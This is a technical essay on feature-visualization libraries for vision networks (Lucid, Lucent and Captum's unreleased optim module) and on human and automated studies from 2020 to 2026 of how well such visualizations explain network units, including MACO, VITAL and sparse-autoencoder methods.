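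Each neuron also has its own web address, so others can check claims about it. For example, OpenAI says that channel 447 of layer 4c in InceptionV1 detects cars and is built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. Readers can open the pages for all three. The address also identifies which network a claim is about, which could otherwise be unclear because at least five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation.

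Lucid needed a lot of upkeep because it depends on TensorFlow 1. TensorFlow 2, released in 2019, runs each operation immediately by default and moved or removed many of the functions that Lucid calls. The transparency notebook also contains Python 2 `print` statements, which Python 3 rejects. Lucid's maintainers had always described it as research code without support. They last pushed a change in February 2023, and the repository is now archived and read-only. A volunteer fork (a separately maintained copy of the code) adapts Lucid to TensorFlow 2, but the larger efforts went into PyTorch.

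### Lucent

According to Lucent's front page, Lim Swee Kiat made the first PyTorch adaptation, and Tom Lieberum developed it further and wrote the documentation. Nearly everything in Lucent will be familiar to a user of Lucid, including `render_vis`, the "layer:channel" strings, Fourier coefficients, the batch index and arithmetic on objectives. By default, Lucent pads the image with gray, shifts it, scales it by a factor from 0.9 to 1.1, rotates it by up to 10 degrees and shifts it again. A rotation of zero degrees is six times as likely as any other single angle. The code quoted in *Note on Feature Visualization (Updating)* uses the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.05.

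Lucent accepts any PyTorch vision network and can list its layers, which is useful because layer names differ between networks. Lucent's own copy of InceptionV1 keeps Lucid's names, such as mixed4a. The documentation's tutorial instead loads GoogLeNet from torchvision, PyTorch's standard collection of vision models, where the corresponding layer is inception4a. The two networks have different weights, so channel 476 in one probably does not match channel 476 in the other.

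Lucent's documented objectives leave out Lucid's whole-layer DeepDream target, class logit, and `L1` and `total_variation` penalties. Users can write these with `wrap_objective`, but they have to account for a difference in sign. Lucid maximizes a score, while PyTorch's optimizers minimize a loss, so Lucent's `channel` returns the *negative* mean activation. Sums of built-in objectives copied from Lucid still work because every term is negated. But if a user copies a custom function that returns a plain activation and adds it to `channel`, the optimizer will raise the channel and suppress the custom target, with no error message.

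### Dot product or cosine similarity

Lucent also differs from Lucid, less obviously, in its direction objective. The README of one Lucent fork notes that `direction_neuron` was changed to use a dot product, which is "more reflective of the original Lucid library". The original Lucent must therefore compute something else, almost certainly cosine similarity, and probably does so in `direction` as well.

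For a direction *v* and an activation vector *a*, the dot product is *v* · *a*, and the cosine similarity is the same number divided by the lengths of both vectors. Take a layer with two channels and *v* = (1, 1), which requests both equally:

| Activations | Dot product | Cosine | Dot product × cosine² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.00 | 2 |
| (10, 10) | 20 | 1.00 | 20 |
| (30, 0) | 30 | 0.71 | 15 |

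The dot product is highest for the lopsided response, the same weakness that plain sums had in the previous section. Cosine similarity gives the two balanced responses the same value. The last column shows a compromise that Lucid offers through an optional exponent named `cossim_pow`. With an exponent of 2, the strong and balanced response scores highest.

The gradients differ too. With respect to *a*, the gradient of the dot product is simply *v*, however large the activations are. For the cosine *c* it is

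(*v*/‖*v*‖ − *c* · *a*/‖*a*‖) / ‖*a*‖,

which shrinks as the activations grow and vanishes once *a* points in the right direction.

In a combined target such as `channel(...) + direction(...)`, Lucent's cosine term with a weight of 1 is tiny beside the channel score and would hardly affect the image, so weights copied from Lucid need retuning. Adding two directions is also no longer the same as choosing one combined direction. Users who want Lucid's default behavior in Lucent can use `channel_weight`, which the documentation describes as a linearly weighted channel activation.

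### Lucent's condition in 2025 and 2026

According to Ecosyste.ms data from April 2025, the *Lucent* repository was created on May 9, 2020, and received its last push on March 21, 2025. It had 623 stars and 21 open issues, and its README still called the software pre-alpha. By November 2024, the maintainer of another Lucent fork thought the original was abandoned and reported that it no longer ran with the default libraries in Google Colab. The March 2025 push shows that "abandoned" was premature, though one push is weak evidence of steady maintenance.

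The documentation is also unfinished. Its installation instructions are for Lieberum's fork instead of the original package, and its example of adding two channels leaves out the layer name, which `channel` requires. People have still used Lucent. Malov used it to make images of neuron pairs for a course project in February 2025. According to its Ecosyste.ms entry, *TorchLight* is a small library whose developer took or adapted much of the code from Lucent to learn the technique.

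### Captum's optim module

"Lucid for PyTorch" can also mean optim, a module intended for Captum, PyTorch's interpretability library. The planned module was closer to an official successor to Lucid than Lucent was. According to the README in a copy of Captum's code, Schubert devised the module, and Ben Egan and Lim developed it with help from Olah and Narine Kokhlikyan. In optim, a loss can target any stage of the process, including the image before or after the random transforms, so a penalty on pixels needs no special handling.

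The module's losses support arithmetic, as Lucid's objectives do. In December 2021 ProGamerGov (2021), in *Optim-wip*, proposed to extend this with absolute values, floor division, means, sums and a wrapper for arbitrary operations. This was pull request 828. (A pull request is a proposed change that others review before it becomes part of the code.) In April 2022 a reviewer with the username aobo-y, who also published Captum's 0.6 and 0.7 releases, asked why the feature should exist at all. PyTorch's tensors, the arrays that hold activations, already support arithmetic. A user could write an ordinary function:

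```python
def new_loss(values):
    return deepdream(values) + layer_activation(values)
```

With composable losses, the same thing is shorter:

```python
new_loss = deepdream + layer_activation
```

The reviewer objected that PyTorch offers more operations than the composable version ever would, and that composable losses do not combine with PyTorch's existing loss functions. ProGamerGov replied that Schubert had designed the module to work like Lucid, and cited its ease of use, automatic tracking of target layers, and convenient targeting of single images in a batch as benefits.

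Tracking is the strongest of these. PyTorch discards a layer's output after use unless the program has asked to record it, so the optimization loop needs a list of layers before it runs the network. A composed loss can build this list by merging the lists of its parts. An ordinary function doesn't expose which layers it will read, so the user has to list them separately, and that list may not match what the function reads. Lucent solves this another way, by passing its objectives a lookup function for the whole network, much like Lucid's `T`, so an ordinary function can request any layer by name.

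The argument from single images is weaker. In the reviewer's version, `deepdream` and `layer_activation` are still objects, and each could store its own batch index before the function adds up their results. The ease-of-use argument holds for short expressions, which are what most people write. For longer ones the reviewer had a point, as the pull request shows: it adds operations one by one that tensors already have, then needs a general wrapper for the rest. There was a similar limit in Lucid's transparency notebook, where gradients had to be blocked outside the objective. A library can reasonably offer both styles, as Lucid did with `wrap_objective`.

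ProGamerGov wrote that the pull request could be skipped for now, and nobody merged it. The module seems to have stalled around the same time. In May 2024, Captum's *Pull requests* page still listed eleven open pull requests for the module, all from April to June 2022. One was for a tutorial on the theme-steered images from *Multimodal Neurons*.

Captum has apparently never released the `captum.optim` module. The notes for versions 0.6 to 0.8 in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* do not mention it, and Captum's *All modules for which code is available* does not list it. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the package page for version 0.9.0 as of July 2026, describes many attribution methods but no feature visualization.

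## What tests found about the visualizations, 2020 to 2026

While programmers were porting Lucid to PyTorch, a group in Tübingen, Germany, started to measure how much Lucid's images help people understand a network. They reasoned that if an image explains a channel, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which photographs activate that channel.

### Predicting activations from pictures

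Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such experiment on a network's intermediate layers. In each trial, a participant chose which of two photographs strongly activated a given channel of InceptionV1. To help, the screen also showed reference images, usually nine that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it very little. In some trials these were photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, and in others they were synthetic images that the researchers made with Lucid 0.3.8, using the channel objective and the diversity term.

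| Experiment | Participants | Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second | 23 | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second | 23 | 1 strong | 65% | 73% |

Participants without reference images did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Synthetic images helped, but photographs helped more, and participants answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople. Channels the researchers picked for their clear visualizations did not score significantly higher than random ones, which is evidence against the suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative.

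The samples are small, but the group later repeated the main result online. A more serious objection is that the reference photographs and the correct answer came from the same extreme end of the channel's activations. If a channel fires on boats, nine photographs of boats on water make it easy to pick a tenth, even for someone who doesn't know whether the channel responds to the hull or the water. Borowski and colleagues replied that people want to explain how networks behave on natural images, so the test should use natural images.

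The group's next experiment, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), addressed this objection more directly. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. Knowing that boats go with water helps little here, because participants have to know which part of the photograph activates the channel.

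Five groups of 50 online workers took the test, each with one kind of reference image or none. They chose correctly 60 percent of the time without reference images, about 67 percent with synthetic images, and 66 to 67 percent with photographs or a mixture of the two. A simple rule that needs no reference images, choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, scored 63 percent. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online workers, so inattention does not explain the low scores.

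This result matters more to the case for Lucid than the first one does. The main argument for optimized images was that they isolate causes, yet they had no measurable advantage on a task designed to reward that. The task is fairly coarse, though, because a patch of fixed size and shape may cover only part of what drives the channel, or may also cover much that doesn't.

### Larger networks and harder choices

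GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and newer networks might have had clearer units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 online participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

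No network tested was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Participants shown photographs chose correctly about 80 percent of the time, with little difference between networks. Synthetic images were less helpful for every network tested with them. Participants shown synthetic images did significantly better on a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than on any other network except GoogLeNet. This fits the older idea that the noise in visualizations and adversarial examples have a common cause.

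The researchers then made the choice slightly harder for two networks by replacing the most extreme photographs in the dataset with ones near the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Only about one photograph in a hundred activates the unit more strongly than these. Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance. Pictures of what excites a unit most were therefore almost no help in predicting its behavior just below the maximum.

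Even the higher scores may overstate how well either kind of image helps people understand a unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the weakly activating references make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn. A participant can then reject a photograph of corn without knowing what the unit does detect. The proposed control replaces the strongly activating references with images that carry almost no information about the feature. If participants still score above 50 percent, they are relying on something other than understanding the feature. Three of Borowski's participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. The patch experiment avoided this problem because it had no weakly activating references.

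### Whether visualizations and photographs take the same path

When people do badly in a test of visualizations, it is hard to know whether the images are bad or people misread them. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) checked the images without human viewers. They chose units in the last layer of InceptionV1 because each stands for a known class. If a visualization of "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

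For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images. Write *s*<sub>same</sub> for the average correlation between photographs of one class, *s*<sub>diff</sub> for photographs of different classes, and *s*<sub>vis</sub> for a visualization and photographs of its own class. The normalized similarity is

(*s*<sub>vis</sub> − *s*<sub>diff</sub>) / (*s*<sub>same</sub> − *s*<sub>diff</sub>),

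which is 1 if the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of something else do. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the value was close to 0. It rose only in the last third, where it would be surprising if it didn't, since the optimizer had been pushing on the final layer.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, which is a broad conclusion to draw from the output units of one network. Most Lucid users look at hidden channels, and an image optimized for a channel of mixed4a passes through far fewer layers than one optimized for an output unit. Optimized images also have odd colors, so it is unsurprising that the earliest layers process them differently from natural images. But the mismatch extends into layers that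 *Feature Visualization* describes as detecting parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should produce activations similar to those from a photograph of a cat.

Researchers also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its behavior on photographs. An outside auditor should therefore not rely on the visualizations.

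### What a maximum can guarantee

The theoretical part of *Don't trust your eyes* examines when a visualization is certain to be informative, assuming that the method works perfectly. For a unit *f* whose output lies between 0 and 1, the viewer receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values, *f*<sub>max</sub> and *f*<sub>min</sub>. The viewer must then predict *f(x)* for a new image *x*.

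Always guessing the midpoint between the two values gives an error of at most (*f*<sub>max</sub> − *f*<sub>min</sub>)/2. For most kinds of function, Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because another function of the same kind has identical extremes but behaves differently in between. For example, two units that take a single-pixel image could both output 0 for black and 1 for white, but one could rise almost immediately as the pixel brightens and the other only just before white. At mid-gray, the first would output nearly 1 and the second nearly 0.

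| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can predict its activation | Can tell whether it is nearer the maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a trained neural network | No | No |
| It is monotonic, or convex | No | No |
| Its output changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
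| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row is perhaps the most surprising. The best image for a weighted sum shows the sign of each weight but not its magnitude.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that covers every function of a given kind, but they don't show how often visualizations mislead in networks that people train. They also don't show that photographs are more reliable, since a completely unknown function could do anything on the next photograph too. The theorem considers only one image for each extreme, while Lucid users often optimize a varied batch and also look at dataset examples.

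Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore, not to confirm, and always combining them with other evidence. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert gave similar advice in 2017, in a sentence that Geirhos and colleagues quote: "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". They presented it as one tool among several and checked their own images against photographs, which showed that a channel for fur responded to a spoon.

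This is a fair reply to anyone who accuses the 2017 article of promising a complete explanation. It is a weaker defense of the narrower claim that optimized images add causal information, because in the patch experiment's mixed condition, five photographs and four synthetic images together were no more helpful than photographs alone. The reply defends visualizations as a source of ideas that photographs would not have suggested, but no experiment has measured how often they give researchers such ideas.

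### Why deeper networks need something else

Lucid's methods for reducing high-frequency noise work well on GoogLeNet, the network its developers tuned them on. They work less well on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another instead of sliding filters across the image. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues made ten Lucid-style images for each of 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and adding more random transformations did not fix it in modern ones.

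They suspect that Lucid's boost for slow waves stops working in very deep networks. This is plausible because the small multiplier on a fast wave slows its growth but doesn't limit how large it can get.

Their method, MACO, does set a limit. Every Fourier coefficient has a magnitude *r*, the strength of the wave, and a phase *φ*, which fixes where its crests fall:

*z* = *r e*<sup>iφ</sup>

Lucid lets the optimizer change both the magnitude *r* and the phase *φ*. MACO fixes *r* at its average over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only *φ*, so the optimizer can shift a fine wave but cannot increase its amplitude. Fixing *r* does little to make objects harder to recognize, because people identify them mainly by phase. MACO also replaces Lucid's transformations with random noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. In the notation *f*(*t*(*g*(*θ*))), MACO changes the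 parameterization *g* and the transformations *t*, but not the objective *f*.

To compare the methods, Fel and colleagues gave images of 500 classes to six other classifiers and counted how often each recognized the intended class. The baseline used Lucid's full set of ten transformations.

| Network visualized | Recognized, MACO | Recognized, Lucid-style |
|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT (transformer) | 64–96% | 25–61% |
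| ViT (transformer) | 48–84% | 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 (convolutional) | 82–97% | 20–64% |

They also ran a version of the patch experiment with 174 people and three networks. MACO's images helped significantly more than Lucid-style ones, and Lucid-style images did not help significantly more than no images at all. That result does not rule out a small benefit. The estimates imply that Lucid-style images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3, while MACO's multiplied them by 2 to 2.5. The 2021 scores of 67 and 60 percent give an odds ratio of about 1.35, so the two experiments found fairly similar, small benefits from Lucid-style images.

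The new experiment used only output units, for classes such as peacocks and hot dogs. A recognizable hot dog makes that task easy, but images for a hidden channel often contain no such familiar object. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on unnatural features, an accurate image may have to look unnatural, and a fixed natural spectrum makes such an image harder to produce.

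### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image to match the distribution of activations that a set of reference images produces in several layers, rather than to maximize an activation. The reference set is usually 50 photographs of a class or 50 image patches that strongly activate a hidden neuron.

For each channel, the method sorts the activations of the generated image by size, does the same for the references, and penalizes the squared difference at each rank. Suppose a channel outputs 1, 9, 7 and 8 at four positions, and the sorted reference values are 0, 1, 2 and 9. The penalty leaves the 9 unchanged but pulls the 8 down toward 2 and the 7 toward 1. This discourages the repeated eyes and wheels that the channel objective rewards. For hidden neurons, the method also weights activations by their relevance to the target, so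 that the grass behind an animal does not appear in a visualization of its ear. The sorting technique comes from research on style transfer, and the most similar example in Lucid is its style-transfer notebook.

The most independent of the automatic tests used CLIP to name the class in each image:

| Network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
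| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

The enormous gap overstates the case against Lucid. According to the supplement to *VITAL*, the "Fourier" baseline used MACO's settings, including its crops and a learning rate of 1.0, whereas *Feature Visualization* used 0.05. On hidden neurons of ResNet50, the baseline's images activated their target neurons less than the best photographs did. Activation maximization normally beats photographs easily on this measure, so these runs were probably poorly tuned.

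VITAL's reference images also give it an advantage when CLIP is used to score the results. CLIP will probably classify an image that imitates 50 photographs of tigers as a tiger, whether or not the network under study relies on everything that makes it look like one. The supplement includes a test of this effect. When the researchers added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6 to 47.3 percent, while the network under study still classified 99.9 percent of the images correctly. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises a similar concern about all hand-designed constraints, including those of Lucid, MACO and VITAL, and proposes EnergyDPS to avoid such bias.

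VITAL's advantage was smaller in tests with people than in CLIP scores. In a study with 42 participants and nine hidden neurons of ResNet50, participants answered correctly 95 percent of the time with VITAL, 89 percent with MACO and 87 percent with the Fourier baseline. In a separate study, 58 people rated VITAL's images clearly higher and described them more accurately. VITAL probably makes more understandable images, but its advantage for hidden neurons is much less certain than it appears from the CLIP scores. Its images for "scorpion" and "water snake" in ViT-L-32 do not clearly show either animal.

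### Sparse autoencoders and brain models

Some recent work keeps activation maximization but changes the target to features learned by a sparse autoencoder. This is a small additional network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one image. Researchers hope that each feature means one thing, whereas a single channel may respond to cats, foxes and cars. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to vision transformers and argues that an explanation should survive controlled experiments and allow precise changes to the model's behavior, as well as provide a readable picture.

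*SALVE* (2025) generates images for such features. For a feature with activation *φ*(*x*), it maximizes

*φ*(*x*) − *λ*₁‖*x*‖² − *λ*₂ TV(*x*),

where the first penalty discourages large pixel values and TV is total variation. This is a target minus two weighted penalties, just like an expression in Lucid, and it also uses random transformations at each step. The unit is new, but the defenses against noise are the old ones, applied to plain pixels. A cleaner target may well give a clearer image. It does not remove the problem that a maximum reveals little about weaker activations.

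Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used models that predict brain activity from a vision network's activations. With these models, they optimized images for the predicted response of single voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain scan, and of whole brain regions. They showed the images for whole regions to people in a scanner and reported that the method worked. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a weighted combination of network features, although it measured brain responses and not what viewers learn about the network.

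*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) found that its images for a brain region that responds to faces did look like faces, but the clearest face did not have the highest activation. The paper therefore recommends running the optimization several times and choosing an image by eye. This is sensible for an illustration but riskier as evidence, because a researcher who expects a face will tend to choose the most face-like result.

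### Faults of the method and of the API

None of the human experiments found a fault in how Lucid evaluates an objective. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, the library worked as intended, but its images were less informative than photographs. A better interface would not have changed that. MACO reduces the noise on deep networks without changing the objective, so that noise is not a fault of `lucid.optvis.objectives` either.

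Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2023 that a fixed number of steps and a fixed diversity weight, tuned on GoogLeNet, did not transfer to other networks. In extreme cases, two units in the same layer needed different weights. So they searched for each unit's weight separately, multiplying it by ten until the images activated the unit less than the strongest photograph did, then narrowing the range in six steps. One batch of images took between 2 and 90 minutes on a graphics card. Lucid accepts `channel(...) - 100 * diversity(...)` for any unit without indicating whether 100 is a suitable weight. Like the inconsistent signs, this is a weakness of the API that a wrapper could fix.

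That expression is technically a combined objective, so the early experiments did test one. But they never isolated the effect of the diversity term, and did not test sums of channels, interpolations or penalized mixtures of targets. No participant in these studies saw an image made for two channels and had to predict what would activate both. Borowski and colleagues listed "combinations of units" as future work in 2020, but the later human experiments still tested units one at a time.
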